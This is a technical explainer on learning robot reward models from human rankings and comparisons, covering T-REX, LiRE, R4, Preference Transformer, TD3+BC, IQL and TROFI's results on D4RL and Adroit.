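Yang and colleagues allowed ten questions per task, each about a pair of 50-step snippets. On ten tasks from Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, they report an average score of 65.3 for OPRIDE and 30.4 for OPRL, though the ten OPRIDE scores they list average 67.3. On six mazes with a four-legged robot, OPRIDE averaged 56.8 and OPRL 27.1. Information Directed Reward Learning, a 2021 method that also chooses questions for the information they provide, came closer to OPRIDE, averaging 57.0 on Meta-World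 and 52.8 on the mazes.

OPRIDE also changes how the policy is trained, by giving less weight to future rewards where the value estimates vary widely. To isolate the effect of question choice, Yang and colleagues kept this change and compared three ways of choosing ten questions on seven Meta-World tasks. The average scores were 58.1 for random questions, 56.8 for reward-model disagreement and 83.5 for OPRIDE's rule, which chooses by value. Disagreement was no better than random choice, and about two thirds of OPRIDE's gain over random questions came from two tasks, inserting a peg and sweeping.

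The drawback is that the computer must update the reward models and value functions after every answer, while the person waits. In *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025) instead select a batch of informative pairs at once, so several people can answer in parallel. They designed their method for learners that can still explore the environment, but batches would also reduce waiting when the learner has only a fixed log.

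### Pairs, sorting and ratings

The form of the questions affects how much work the person has to do. The table compares four ways of judging 50 trajectories, assuming the person watches both trajectories for every comparison.

| Form | Answers | Viewings | Ordered pairs obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare every pair | 1,225 | 2,450 | 1,225 |
| Compare 237 separate pairs | 237 | 474 | 237 |
| Sort the whole list | at most 237 | at most 474 | 1,225 |
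| Rate into five equal classes | 50 | 50 | 1,000 |

The figure for sorting comes from *merge sort*, which splits the trajectories into two halves, sorts each half, and merges the results. To merge two sorted lists, the person repeatedly compares the worst remaining trajectory from each and moves the worse of the two to the new list. Sorting 25 trajectories takes at most 94 comparisons and merging two lists of 25 takes at most 49, so the total is at most 94 + 94 + 49 = 237. In general, n trajectories take at most

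nk − 2ᵏ + 1

comparisons, where k is log₂ n rounded up. No method can guarantee fewer than 215 for a list of 50, because 214 yes-or-no answers cannot distinguish all the possible orders.

At half a minute per comparison, 237 comparisons take about two hours, while comparing every pair takes ten hours. Sorting 109 trajectories, or 5% of hopper's medium log, takes up to 636 comparisons, which would take more than five hours. Sorting the whole log could take 184 hours, so it matters that TROFI did about as well with small subsets.

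Ratings need far fewer viewings but give no order within a class. Kharyal and colleagues asked eight people to rate 100 snippets in one or both of two robot tasks and let them choose the number of classes. They used between 4 and 12, and some classes contained only one snippet. Participants reported a low average workload of 2.05 on a scale from 1 to 7. They didn't also compare pairs, so the study doesn't show whether rating or comparing is easier.

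Someone could also combine ratings and sorting by rating 50 trajectories into five classes of ten and then sorting each class. This would take 50 ratings and up to 125 comparisons, for a total of at most 300 viewings. However, sorting within the classes wouldn't correct the placement of a trajectory rated into the wrong class.

### What one wrong answer costs

A mistake during sorting can reverse more or fewer pairs depending on where it happens. Suppose that in the last merge every trajectory in list B is better than every trajectory in list A. If the person gets only the first comparison wrong, the worst trajectory in B goes to the bottom of the final ranking, below all 25 from A. This reverses 25 of the 1,225 pairs, or 2%. If the person instead labels 237 separately chosen pairs, one wrong answer affects only one label, or 0.4%.

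A wrong answer usually does less damage when the two trajectories are close in quality. In *binary insertion*, the person compares a new trajectory with the middle of the sorted list, then with the middle of the better or worse half, depending on the answer, and so on. If one answer is wrong and the rest are right, the new trajectory ends up next to the one it was wrongly compared with. Confusing two neighbours therefore reverses only one pair, but a careless mistake on an obvious comparison can reverse dozens.

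A misplaced trajectory can also cause further errors. If the best trajectory ends up in the middle of the list, new trajectories compared with it will go into the lower half even when the person answers correctly. One precaution is to have three people answer each question and take the majority. This takes at most 711 answers for 50 trajectories, fewer than the 1,225 needed to compare every pair once. If each person independently errs 10% of the time, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time. Taking the majority doesn't help if the same thing misleads all three.

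### Building short lists by insertion

*Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2024) presents LiRE, a method that uses binary insertion to build ranked lists of 25-step snippets. The person can answer "better", "worse" or "equal" to each comparison, and an equal snippet joins the group it was compared with. By default, LiRE starts a new list after 100 questions. It then uses all the pairs from each list as training labels.

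In tests, LiRE used 100 questions to rank about 47 snippets, which produced about 1,100 labelled pairs. Using those questions for separate comparisons would have covered 200 snippets but produced only 100 labelled pairs. LiRE therefore covers less variety but provides more information about how each snippet compares with the others.

The table shows average success rates over eight Meta-World tasks with 500 questions. The true reward determined the answers, and training directly on the true reward gave 86.1%. The "linear" formula replaces the exponentials in Bradley–Terry with the predicted returns.

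| Reward-model training | Separate pairs | LiRE lists |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, 300 passes over the data | 40.4% | 45.9% |
| Bradley–Terry, 5,000 passes | 56.7% | 74.6% |
| Linear formula, 300 passes | 53.7% | 74.8% |

Lists did better than separate pairs in every row, by 5 to 21 points depending on how the reward model was trained. In Choi and colleagues' most striking comparison, LiRE with 200 questions beat separate pairs with 1,000 on seven of eight tasks, but LiRE also had the advantage of the linear formula. Longer lists helped further on the two tasks where they varied the length. On the lever-pulling task, one list of 500 questions gave 99.3% success, compared with 95.7% for five lists of 100 and 70.2% for separate pairs, all with the linear formula.

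Choi and colleagues also randomly replaced up to 30% of the answers with wrong ones. Success fell less with lists than with separate pairs, even though one wrong answer can reverse several pairs in a list. This is probably because each snippet in a list appears in many pairs, so correct labels can outweigh the reversed ones.

Evidence from human judges is much more limited. One of the researchers answered 200 questions for each method on a single button-pressing task. With the Bradley–Terry formula, lists gave a 78.3% success rate, compared with 38.0% for separate pairs.

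With insertion, each question depends on the previous answer, so several people can't work on the same list at once. Active selection doesn't always improve results. When Choi and colleagues used OPRL's disagreement rule to choose snippets for each new list, performance improved on two tasks and worsened on a third. They suggest that the rule may pick too many similar snippets that are hard to tell apart.

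### Ties and "not sure"

Ties are common in logs recorded from a single policy. In halfcheetah's medium log, the average trajectory scores about 41 on the normalised scale and the best scores 45. A person forced to rank such similar trajectories would often order them arbitrarily.

The answers "equal" and "not sure" need different treatment. "Equal" means the person judged the two returns to be about the same. LiRE gives such a pair a target probability of 0.5, which pulls the predicted returns together. "Not sure" may only mean that the person couldn't see what happened, or that one run was faster and the other safer. Treating it as a tie would train the reward model on a judgement the person didn't make. Christiano and colleagues offered both options in 2017 and discarded pairs that people couldn't compare.

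Labeling snippets "equal" too readily loses information. Choi and colleagues' simulations treated two snippets as equal if their returns, which could range from 0 to 250, differed by less than 12.5. A smaller threshold improved the results. Raising the threshold to 25 removed most of the advantage of lists over separate pairs on one of the button-pressing tasks.

Ties can also produce false labels when they are combined. If three snippets have returns of 100, 110 and 120 and the threshold is 12.5, the first and third each tie with the second, so both may join its group. LiRE then labels the first and third equal, although they differ by 20 and a direct comparison would have separated them. Comparing the lowest and highest members of a large group would reveal the error.

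If the person sorting is not sure how a new trajectory compares with a ranked one, they can compare it with a neighbour of that ranked trajectory, since a slightly different run may be easier to judge. If they are still not sure, leaving the new trajectory out of the ranking is safer than guessing, and it stays in the log either way.

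## Fitting a reward model to the ranked trajectories

The reward model uses a ranking of a few trajectories to assign a reward to every state in the log. TROFI fits it with the same short procedure as T-REX.

### The T-REX procedure

T-REX starts with a ranked list and a neural network whose weights are random at first. Training then repeats five steps:

1. Draw two trajectories at random from the ranking. Call the lower-ranked one A and the higher-ranked one B.
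2. Cut a snippet of the same length from each, starting at a random point.
3. Apply the network to every state in both snippets and add up the outputs, which gives the predicted returns R_A and R_B.
4. Compute the loss, which is −ln P, where P is the Bradley–Terry probability that B beats A.
5. Adjust the network's weights slightly to reduce the loss.

Written out, the loss is

loss = −ln [ exp(R_B) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B)) ] = ln(1 + exp(R_A − R_B)).

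This is the *cross-entropy* loss, the usual one for training classifiers. The network in effect learns to identify which of two snippets came from the higher-ranked trajectory, and it doesn't need a simulator to do this.

Suppose the predicted returns are 2.0 for B and 1.0 for A. Then P is 0.731 and the loss is 0.313. The loss falls at a rate of 1 − P = 0.269 as R_B rises, and rises at the same rate as R_A rises. The update therefore pushes up the predicted reward of every state in B's snippet and pushes down that of every state in A's, both with a weight of 0.269. The weight is larger when the network has the pair in the wrong order and almost vanishes when it is confidently right:

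| R_B | R_A | P | Loss | Gradient weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.731 | 0.313 | 0.269 |
| 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.269 | 1.313 | 0.731 |
| 6.0 | 1.0 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

All the states in a snippet get the same weight, so it takes many pairs to identify which moments made the better run better. A posture's predicted reward rises if it occurs mainly in good runs, but if it is equally common in good and bad runs, the increases and decreases roughly cancel.

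### The settings and the reasons for them

Brown and colleagues used different settings for simulated robots and for Atari games:

| Setting | Simulated robots | Atari games |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The robot's state | Four consecutive screen images |
| Network | Three layers of 256 units | Four convolutional layers, then 64 units |
| Snippet length | 50 steps | 50 to 100 observations |
| Snippet pairs | 5,000 | 6,000 |
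| Training updates | 10,000, with 64 pairs each | 30,000 |
| Learning rate (Adam optimiser) | 0.0001 | 0.00005 |
| Number of networks | Five, averaged | One |
| Scaling of the output | Division by its standard deviation | Sigmoid, which maps it to between 0 and 1 |

They also masked the score and the number of lives on the Atari screens. Otherwise the network could have learned to read the score instead of learning what good play looks like.

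Short snippets may show too little to distinguish a good run from a bad one, but long snippets give fewer distinct examples. In the racing game Enduro, short snippets produced policies that scored no points, so Brown and colleagues switched to whole trajectories for that game, keeping only every third to sixth frame. Kharyal and colleagues showed human raters hopper clips of up to 200 steps because 50 were too few to judge the behaviour. They avoided much longer clips because reward models are harder to train on those.

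For Atari, the snippet from the better trajectory must start no earlier than the snippet from the worse one. Otherwise, a pair might combine the opening of a good Breakout game, when the wall of bricks is intact, with a late stage of a poor game, when many bricks are gone. The label would then mark the intact wall as better. The rule also encourages rewards that rise as the game progresses. Brown and colleagues found that it worked better than choosing both starting points freely.

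The five networks for the robots each train on different random pairs, and averaging their outputs reduces the effect of errors specific to any one network. A ranking doesn't determine the scale of the rewards, so one network's outputs may be several times as large as another's and would dominate a plain average. Dividing each network's outputs by their standard deviation prevents this without changing the order of policies under each network, because the divisor is positive.

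The sigmoid used for Atari keeps the rewards in a range that suits the policy-training algorithm, but it can change the order of trajectories. For example, a trajectory with rewards of 3 and −1 has a higher total than one with rewards of 0.9 and 0.9 (2 versus 1.8), but a lower total after the sigmoid (1.22 versus 1.42). The sigmoid also makes every reward positive, so prolonging a game always increases its return.

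### What snippets add, and which labels they get wrong

A trajectory of 1,000 steps contains 951 snippets of 50 steps, so two such trajectories give about 900,000 snippet pairs, most of which overlap heavily. Cutting each trajectory into 20 separate pieces gives a more realistic count of 400 pairs, or 26,400 for a ranking of twelve trajectories. This is far more training data than the ranking's 66 pairs of whole trajectories, but it contains no additional human judgements.

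The drawback is that each snippet inherits the rank of its whole trajectory, and a good run has bad moments. Suppose that 80% of the snippets from a good run show steady hopping and 20% show stumbling, while only 30% of those from a poor run show steady hopping. A random pair then falls into one of three cases:

- The good run's snippet is better, so the label is right: 0.8 × 0.7 = 56%.
- The poor run's snippet is better, so the label is wrong: 0.2 × 0.3 = 6%.
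- Both snippets show the same behaviour, so the label is arbitrary: 38%.

When the two snippets differ, the label is right about 90% of the time, and over many pairs the network still learns that steady hopping is better. Runs next to each other in the ranking give much weaker evidence. If two such runs hop steadily in 55% and 50% of their snippets, only 55% of the labels on differing snippets are right.

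Some of these errors don't average out. Suppose one run sprints for 150 steps and falls, while another shuffles for 1,000 steps, and a person ranks the shuffling run higher because it never fell. Most snippets from the first run show only sprinting, but they are labeled worse than the snippets of shuffling, and cutting more snippets repeats the error. Correcting it requires a run that sprints without falling and is ranked above both. Brown and colleagues recorded 1,000 steps for each robot demonstration, so large differences in length mattered less for them than in D4RL's hopper logs, where a fall ends the episode.

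*Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression* (2020) makes a stronger assumption about snippets than T-REX, which only requires snippets from the better trajectory to be better more often than not. Its method fits a snippet's total reward to the trajectory's estimated return, scaled by the snippet's share of the trajectory's length. The rewards in a 50-step snippet from a 1,000-step trajectory should therefore add up to a twentieth of the estimated return, which treats every part of the trajectory as equally good.

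### Results with correct rankings

For each Atari game, Brown and colleagues took twelve demonstrations from a partly trained policy and ranked them by true score, which gave 66 ordered pairs. They then trained a new policy in the game with the reward learned from these pairs.

| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX policy |
|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,335.7 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221.3 |
| Enduro | 84 | 586.8 |
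| Hero | 13,235 | 0 |
| Pong | −6 | −2.0 |
| Q\*bert | 800 | 32,345.8 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747.3 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,032.5 |

The policy more than doubled the best demonstration's score in four games and fell short of it only in Hero. These figures come from the best of three training runs, so a typical run may do worse.

T-REX failed completely on Hero, a game that combines finding a way through a maze with blowing up walls, rescuing people and destroying enemies. Brown and colleagues suggest that the learned reward extrapolated poorly in such a complex game. They saw a similar pattern with recordings of novice human players. T-REX beat the best human recording in Q\*bert, Space Invaders and Video Pinball, but not in Ms Pacman or Montezuma's Revenge, which also involve mazes and competing aims.

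Performance on the simulated robots was measured by distance travelled. The best of nine poor hopper demonstrations covered 3.7 units, and the T-REX policy covered 15.1, close to the 15.9 of a policy trained on the true reward. With 24 halfcheetah demonstrations, the distance rose from 89.9 to 143.4, compared with 199.1 for the true reward. The T-REX policies also received the benchmark's standard penalty for large torques, so part of their reward came from a formula, but the penalty alone did not make the robots move forward.

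On the four-legged ant robot, however, the T-REX policy covered only 7.3 units, although the best of its 40 demonstrations covered 54.6. A policy trained on the true reward covered 182.2, so the task was learnable. Even a correct and fairly long ranking can therefore produce a poor reward model.

### Comparing whole lists: the R4 loss

T-REX's loss looks at two trajectories at a time. R4, the rating-based method from Kharyal and colleagues, instead draws one trajectory from each rating class, ranks them by predicted return, and penalises the squared difference between predicted and correct ranks. Suppose three trajectories have ratings of 1, 2 and 0, and the predicted returns put them in places 0, 2 and 1. The loss is

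[ (0 − 1)² + (2 − 2)² + (1 − 0)² ] / 3 = 2/3.

Ordinary ranks are unsuitable for this kind of training because they stay the same when a return changes slightly, so they don't show which way to adjust the network. R4 replaces them with *soft ranks*, which change smoothly with the returns. For returns of 3.2, 1.0 and 4.5, the ordinary ranks are 1, 0 and 2, and one set of soft ranks is 1.5, 0.7 and 2.5. With less smoothing, soft ranks usually match the ordinary ones.

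When two trajectories are already in the correct order, with returns of 2.0 and 1.0, T-REX's loss is still 0.313, so training keeps widening the gap. R4's loss reaches zero once the ranks are right, whatever the sizes of the gaps. A trajectory three places off adds nine times as much to R4's loss as one that is a single place off.

In their user study, Kharyal and colleagues trained reward models on 100 ratings per person and then trained policies by trial and error in the simulator. On hopper, the average final return was 1,410 with R4 and 724 with the earlier rating-based loss. On Reacher, where a robot arm has to reach a target, returns are negative, and the average was −27.7 with R4 and −44.6 with the earlier loss. Simulated ratings based on the true return worked only slightly better than human ones, even though people often gave different ratings to clips with similar returns.

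It is unclear whether R4's loss is better than T-REX's for a ranked list. Kharyal and colleagues compared R4 with three methods that learn from pairwise comparisons, and R4 reached the highest final return on four of six simulated tasks. But R4 learned from ratings on a detailed scale and used its own schedule for collecting them, so the loss may not explain the difference.

### Rewards that depend on what came before

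T-REX gives a state the same reward however the robot got there, but human judgements can depend on what the robot did earlier. For example, whether a robot has completed a double backflip depends on how many times it has already rotated, which a snapshot of its joints doesn't show.

Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, use a transformer, a type of network that can relate each step to others in a sequence. The predicted return of a snippet becomes

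R = Σₜ wₜ r̂ₜ,

where the reward r̂ₜ depends on all the steps up to t, and the weight wₜ depends on the whole snippet. The weights allow a few decisive moments, such as a robot flipping over, to count for more than the rest. With 300 human comparisons, this model taught the hopper robot to do double backflips, while a reward model that looked at one step at a time failed.

*PrefMMT* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) processes states and actions as separate sequences before combining them, so that the model can learn, for example, that a gentle motion matters more when the object is fragile. *PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares PrefMMT with a per-step model on labels from up to 100 crowdworkers per task. The table gives average scores from all three papers, which all used offline reinforcement learning and human comparisons of snippets. Meta-World scores are success rates.

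| Source and tasks | Per-step model | Preference Transformer | PrefMMT | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, hopper and walker2d | 62.4 | 83.7 | – | 84.4 |
| Kim and colleagues, ant mazes | 20.2 | 49.4 | – | 58.8 |
| Zhao and colleagues, hopper and walker2d | 69.5 | 83.0 | 88.3 | 76.0 |
| Zhao and colleagues, ant mazes | 17.3 | 41.1 | 56.4 | 48.8 |
| Zhao and colleagues, Meta-World | 63.3 | 62.3 | 73.1 | 62.6 |
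| Yuan and colleagues, three D4RL robots | 60.7 | – | 77.4 | – |
| Yuan and colleagues, ant mazes | 25.6 | – | 48.6 | – |
| Yuan and colleagues, Meta-World | 62.7 | – | 73.4 | – |

History helps most in the mazes, where the value of a movement depends on which way the robot is heading. On hopper and walker2d, most of the gain comes from one log. In Kim and colleagues' results, the per-step model scores 11.6 on hopper's medium-replay log and Preference Transformer scores 84.5. On the other logs, they average 79.4 and 83.5. The per-step model even beats PrefMMT on one of Yuan and colleagues' tasks, closing a window, with a success rate of 75.4% against 74.4%. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to the task's fixed sequence of movements, which people judge in nearly the same way.

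These models also complicate relabelling. To reward a step, Preference Transformer takes in the most recent transitions and outputs r̂ₜ for the last one, without the weight wₜ. The relabelled rewards therefore don't add up to the quantity that training fitted to people's choices. The same state and action can also receive different rewards in different trajectories, depending on earlier transitions that aren't part of a standard policy's input.

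A per-step model suits rankings based on the benchmark's return, because that return is itself a sum of per-step rewards. The T-REX results above and TROFI's both used such rankings. Kim and colleagues found that per-step models did better on some easier tasks, including hopper and walker2d, when the preferences came from the true reward than when they came from people. Good results with simulated rankings may therefore overstate how well a per-step model would learn from a person's ranking.

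### Checks before relabelling the log

A basic check is to set aside some rankings during training and see whether the reward model predicts them. Yuan and colleagues train on 90% of their labelled pairs and keep the version of the network with the lowest loss on the other 10%. With a ranked list, setting aside whole trajectories is better, because snippets from the same trajectory overlap and the network may recognise them. Setting aside two of twelve trajectories leaves 45 pairs for training and 21 for testing.

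If the ranking is reliable, accuracy should be close to 100% on whole trajectories but lower on snippets. In the example of the two hopping runs, even a perfect reward model would agree only with the 56% of snippet labels that are right and half of the 38% that are arbitrary, or about 75% in total. If accuracy on the training snippets is much higher than that, the network has probably memorised the trajectories.

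When some true returns are known, plotting them against the predicted returns shows whether the reward model also works beyond the range of the ranked trajectories. Brown and colleagues found a close match in five Atari games, and in all five the learned policy beat the best demonstration. The match was weaker in Pong, Q\*bert and Hero, and for the ant robot. But a weak match doesn't always mean failure. The Q\*bert policy scored 40 times as much as the best demonstration by repeatedly luring an enemy off the edge, a trick that none of the demonstrations contained.

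Comparing runs of similar length makes this check more informative. On hopper, longer runs usually have higher returns, so a reward model that outputs 1 at every step would show a strong correlation without having learned anything about how to move.

A reward model that matches the true returns more closely doesn't guarantee a better policy. Kharyal and colleagues measured how similarly the learned and true rewards order trajectories, on a scale from −1 to 1. On a task where a simulated cheetah has to run, R4 scored 0.60 and the comparison-based method PEBBLE scored 0.88, yet R4's policy earned a return of 748 and PEBBLE's 464. The two scores are probably based on different trajectories, since they use those that came up during training.

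A reward model can predict rankings correctly for the wrong reason. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) gives the example of CoinRun, a game in which the coin is always on the right, so a learner can confuse running right with getting the coin. Held-out trajectories from the same game would not reveal the mistake. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) reports reward models with very low test error that still produced poor policies, because optimising the learned reward led the policies into unfamiliar states where predicted rewards were high but true rewards were low. Watching the unranked trajectories with the highest and lowest predicted returns is a useful precaution, since the relabelled log will contain them too.

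Even a reward model that ranks whole runs correctly for sensible reasons may give little information about individual steps. A failed run can include progress, and a successful one can include a slip and a recovery, but a judgement about the whole run doesn't show when either happened. Nie, Fan and colleagues (*Event2Reward*, 2026) tested how much this matters, using models that estimate how much of a task a robot arm has completed from camera images. The policy received extra reward when the estimate rose and lost reward when it fell.

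All the models started from labels based on elapsed time in successful runs. Without further labels, the average success rate over the course of policy training was 19.6% on four simulated tasks. Adding judgements about which of two trajectories was better left it at 19.4%. Adding comparisons between moments in the same run, such as just before and just after the robot drops a cup, raised it to 36.7%.

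The size of the differences also matters. When Nie and colleagues continued training with only the comparisons between moments, the model ordered those moments correctly 58.9% of the time, compared with 54.5% for the combined version. But its estimates varied by only 0.002 on average within a run, on a scale from 0 to 1, so the extra rewards were too small to help much. Dividing by the standard deviation, as T-REX does, would have enlarged them. These policies learned by trial and error, so the results may not carry over fully to training on a fixed log. T-REX's snippets also offer some protection, because they make the reward model separate good runs from bad ones at many points, not just by their totals.

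A person can check for this problem by marking the moments where a few runs went wrong and seeing whether the predicted reward drops there. In Nie and colleagues' experiments with real robots, marking these moments in five flawed runs took about a minute per task.

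## Training the policy on the relabelled log

Relabelling takes a single pass through the log. The reward model scores each recorded state, so a transition (s, a, s′) becomes (s, a, r̂(s), s′). The policy then trains on the stored rewards, and the reward model is not used again. Shin and colleagues' algorithm relabels the log in one line, then runs any offline reinforcement learning method on the result in another.

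TROFI's reward depends only on the state, so every action in a given state earns the same immediate reward. One action can be better than another only by leading to better states. Training therefore depends heavily on estimates of future reward.

### Why the policy learns from the whole log

Ranking 5% of hopper's medium log covers about 109 trajectories, or 50,000 of its million transitions. The other 950,000 also record how torques change the hopper's posture from one step to the next, and this information is equally valid whether or not a run was ranked. Without it, the policy would have far fewer examples of recovering from a stumble, and fewer points where the start of one run can join the end of a better one. *Expert or not?* (2025) gives this kind of stitching as the reason for using offline reinforcement learning on mixed data.

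The ranked trajectories also get predicted rewards. Their ranks are no longer used, so even the top-ranked trajectory can contain low rewards.

The reward model may be wrong about behaviour that no ranked trajectory contains, and relabelling copies those errors into the log. Offline training limits their effect in one way, because the model scores only recorded states and the policy can't collect wrongly predicted rewards in states outside the log.

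### Values for actions that nobody tried

No such limit applies to the values of actions. Most offline algorithms train a network Q(s, a) to estimate the discounted return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. For each transition, the network's output should match the target

r̂(s) + γ Q(s′, π(s′)).

The state s′ comes from the log, but π(s′) is the action that the current policy would choose there, and the log may contain nothing like it. The network then has to extrapolate, and some of its estimates will be too high. Training pushes the policy towards actions with high estimates, including these overestimated ones. In a simulator, the robot would try the action and fall over, and the result would correct the estimate, but with a fixed log the action is never tried, so the estimate isn't corrected.

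The errors also build up, because each estimate is part of the target for another. Suppose that at every step the network overestimates the value of the policy's action by 0.5, on top of the error carried back from later steps. The total error E in the target then satisfies E = γ(E + 0.5), so E = 49.5 when γ = 0.99. If rewards are at most 1 per step, no true value can exceed 100, so this error is about half the maximum.

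### TD3+BC

Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, call this problem extrapolation error. Their answer, TD3+BC, adds behaviour cloning to TD3, an algorithm for learning by trial and error. TD3 already reduces overestimation somewhat by training two value networks and using the lower estimate in the target. Its policy maximises Q(s, π(s)). The TD3+BC policy instead maximises the average over the log of

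λ Q(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)²,

where a is the logged action. The first term favours actions with high estimated values. The second is the cloning term, which penalises distance from what the log contains, so the policy departs from a logged action only when the estimated gain is large enough.

The weight λ is

λ = α / (average of |Q(s, a)|),

with α = 2.5. Fujimoto and Gu divide by the average value because the two terms would otherwise have unrelated sizes. With actions between −1 and 1, the penalty for each torque is at most 4, but values grow with the rewards. This normalisation is especially useful for a learned reward, since a ranking doesn't determine its scale.

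However, it doesn't remove the effect of an additive constant. In a task without early endings, adding c to every reward adds c/(1 − γ) to every value, or 100c when γ = 0.99. Suppose values average 300 and, near the logged action, rise by 30 per unit of change in the action. If the policy's action deviates from the logged one by x, the objective changes by 0.25x − x², which is highest at x = 0.125. The table shows the effect of changing the rewards.

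| Change to every reward | Average value | Rise in value per unit of action | Best deviation from the logged action |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 30 | 0.125 |
| Multiply by 3 | 900 | 90 | 0.125 |
| Subtract 2 | 100 | 30 | 0.375 |

Subtracting 2 from every reward doesn't change which policy is best, but it makes the trained policy move three times as far from the log. Comparisons of equal-length snippets don't determine this constant, so its arbitrary value in the reward model can affect how closely the policy copies the log.

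Fujimoto and Gu also rescale each feature of the state to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, which helps slightly. The cloning term matters far more. Without it, their algorithm did badly on everything except some logs of random behaviour. *Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Tarasov, Kurenkov and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar result for ReBRAC, which extends TD3+BC with deeper networks, extra normalisation inside the value networks, and a second cloning penalty in the value target. Removing the policy's cloning term cut ReBRAC's average score on the robot locomotion logs from 80.6 to 22.8.

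Choosing the strength of the cloning term is difficult with only a relabelled log, because there is no simulator in which to test policies. A reliable default is therefore valuable. In Fujimoto and Gu's tests, values of α between 2 and 3 worked about equally well, while 1 and 4 reduced performance on some logs. Tarasov and colleagues tried a much wider range of strengths for TD3+BC. A setting drawn at random had an expected average score of 49.8, Fujimoto and Gu's default scored 63.4, and the best setting for each log gave an average of 71.8. Fujimoto and Gu suggest strengthening the cloning term if the value estimates diverge, which can be checked without a simulator.

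The cloning term pulls the policy towards bad logged actions as strongly as towards good ones, which is a drawback when the log mixes skill levels. Fujimoto and Gu tested TD3+BC on equal mixtures of random and expert transitions. It scored 101.9 on halfcheetah and 112.2 on hopper, but only 28.8 on walker2d. CQL, an algorithm that lowers the estimated values of unlogged actions, scored 100.3 on the same walker2d data.

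An average score can also hide unreliable behaviour. Fujimoto and Gu found that policies from all the offline algorithms they examined varied much more in performance between episodes than policies TD3 trained by trial and error. Their performance also depended on exactly when training stopped. This is a serious problem on a real robot, where there may be only one policy and no chance to compare several. Even so, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents TD3+BC as a simple and strong baseline.

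### IQL

*Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (Kostrikov, Nair and Levine, 2021) introduces IQL, an algorithm that avoids evaluating unlogged actions. It trains a second network, V(s), to estimate the value of the better logged actions in each state. A setting τ controls how much more heavily training penalises estimates that are too low than estimates that are too high. If half the logged actions in a state are worth 0 and half are worth 10, ordinary averaging gives 5, while V gives 7 with τ = 0.7 and 9 with τ = 0.9. The target for Q becomes r̂(s) + γV(s′), which doesn't depend on the action the policy would choose. The policy then clones the logged actions, weighting each by exp(β(Q(s, a) − V(s))) so that better actions count more. With true rewards, IQL and TD3+BC had similar totals on nine locomotion logs, 692.4 and 677.4. On six mazes where a four-legged robot has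 to combine parts of different runs, IQL's total was 378.0 and TD3+BC's was 163.8.

The two algorithms also react differently to the arbitrary offset and scale of a learned reward. Adding a constant to the reward shifts Q and V equally, so IQL's weights stay the same unless episodes can end early. Rescaling the reward does change the weights. With β = 3, an action whose Q-value exceeds V by 0.5 gets a weight of 4.5, and doubling the rewards raises that weight to 20. Kostrikov and colleagues therefore divide the locomotion rewards by the difference between the best and worst returns in the log, and the same can be done with predicted returns.

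### TROFI's main results

Sestini and colleagues tested the full procedure on the twelve D4RL logs, ranking trajectories by true return instead of using human judges. They trained each policy with TD3+BC at α = 2.5, repeated each experiment with five random seeds, and averaged the normalised score over the last 100 evaluation episodes. The true-reward baseline used the same policy training.

TROFI's twelve scores total 1,017.5, compared with 992.0 for the true reward and 582.6 for behaviour cloning. ORIL, which learns a reward by training a classifier to recognise expert behaviour, totals 805.9 even though it received extra expert trajectories. It did especially badly on the expert logs, probably because their trajectories are too similar for the classifier to separate good from bad.

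TROFI's lead over the true reward depends on choosing the best ranked share for each log, because using the same share for every log gives a total of at most 987.3. The safer conclusion is that an accurate ranking works about as well as the true reward in this setting, and the individual scores support this. The table lists the true reward's score before the slash and TROFI's after it.

| Log | hopper | halfcheetah | walker2d |
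|---|---|---|---|
| medium | 59.3 / 80.3 | 48.2 / 55.1 | 83.8 / 76.8 |
| medium-replay | 64.2 / 86.1 | 44.2 / 45.3 | 78.1 / 52.7 |
| medium-expert | 98.4 / 99.8 | 88.9 / 92.5 | 110.2 / 111.1 |
| expert | 110.2 / 111.3 | 96.2 / 96.1 | 110.3 / 110.4 |

The two scores are within four points of each other on seven of the twelve logs. TROFI gains 43 points on hopper's medium and medium-replay logs and loses 32 on walker2d's. The walker2d medium-replay score is uncertain because its five runs differed widely.

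The margin over behaviour cloning is too large for a different reason. Sestini and colleagues' cloning scores are identical to Fujimoto and Gu's, which came from the first release of the D4RL logs, while TROFI and the true-reward baseline used a later release. Fujimoto and Gu warn against comparing scores across the two releases.

Kostrikov and colleagues report cloning scores for the later release on all the logs except the expert ones. Those nine scores total 466.7, compared with 309.9 in Sestini and colleagues' table. The biggest differences are on walker2d, where cloning scores 75.3 instead of 11.4 on the medium log and 107.5 instead of 12.0 on medium-expert. With Kostrikov and colleagues' scores, TROFI's lead over cloning on the nine logs falls from 390 points to 233.

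Kostrikov and colleagues also list scores for cloning only the 10% of trajectories with the highest returns. These scores total 666.2 on the nine logs, close to TROFI's 699.7. Someone without true returns could do the same with predicted returns, without needing a value function. But this approach can't stitch runs together, and on the six mazes it totals 134.2, about a third of IQL's score.

### The failure on the Adroit hand tasks

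Sestini and colleagues also tried TROFI on the Adroit tasks, in which a simulated robot hand turns a pen, opens a door, hammers a nail or moves a ball. Each task has three logs. TROFI's scores on the twelve logs totalled 128.4, far below the 706.6 of behaviour cloning. Most of TROFI's total came from the expert log for the pen task.

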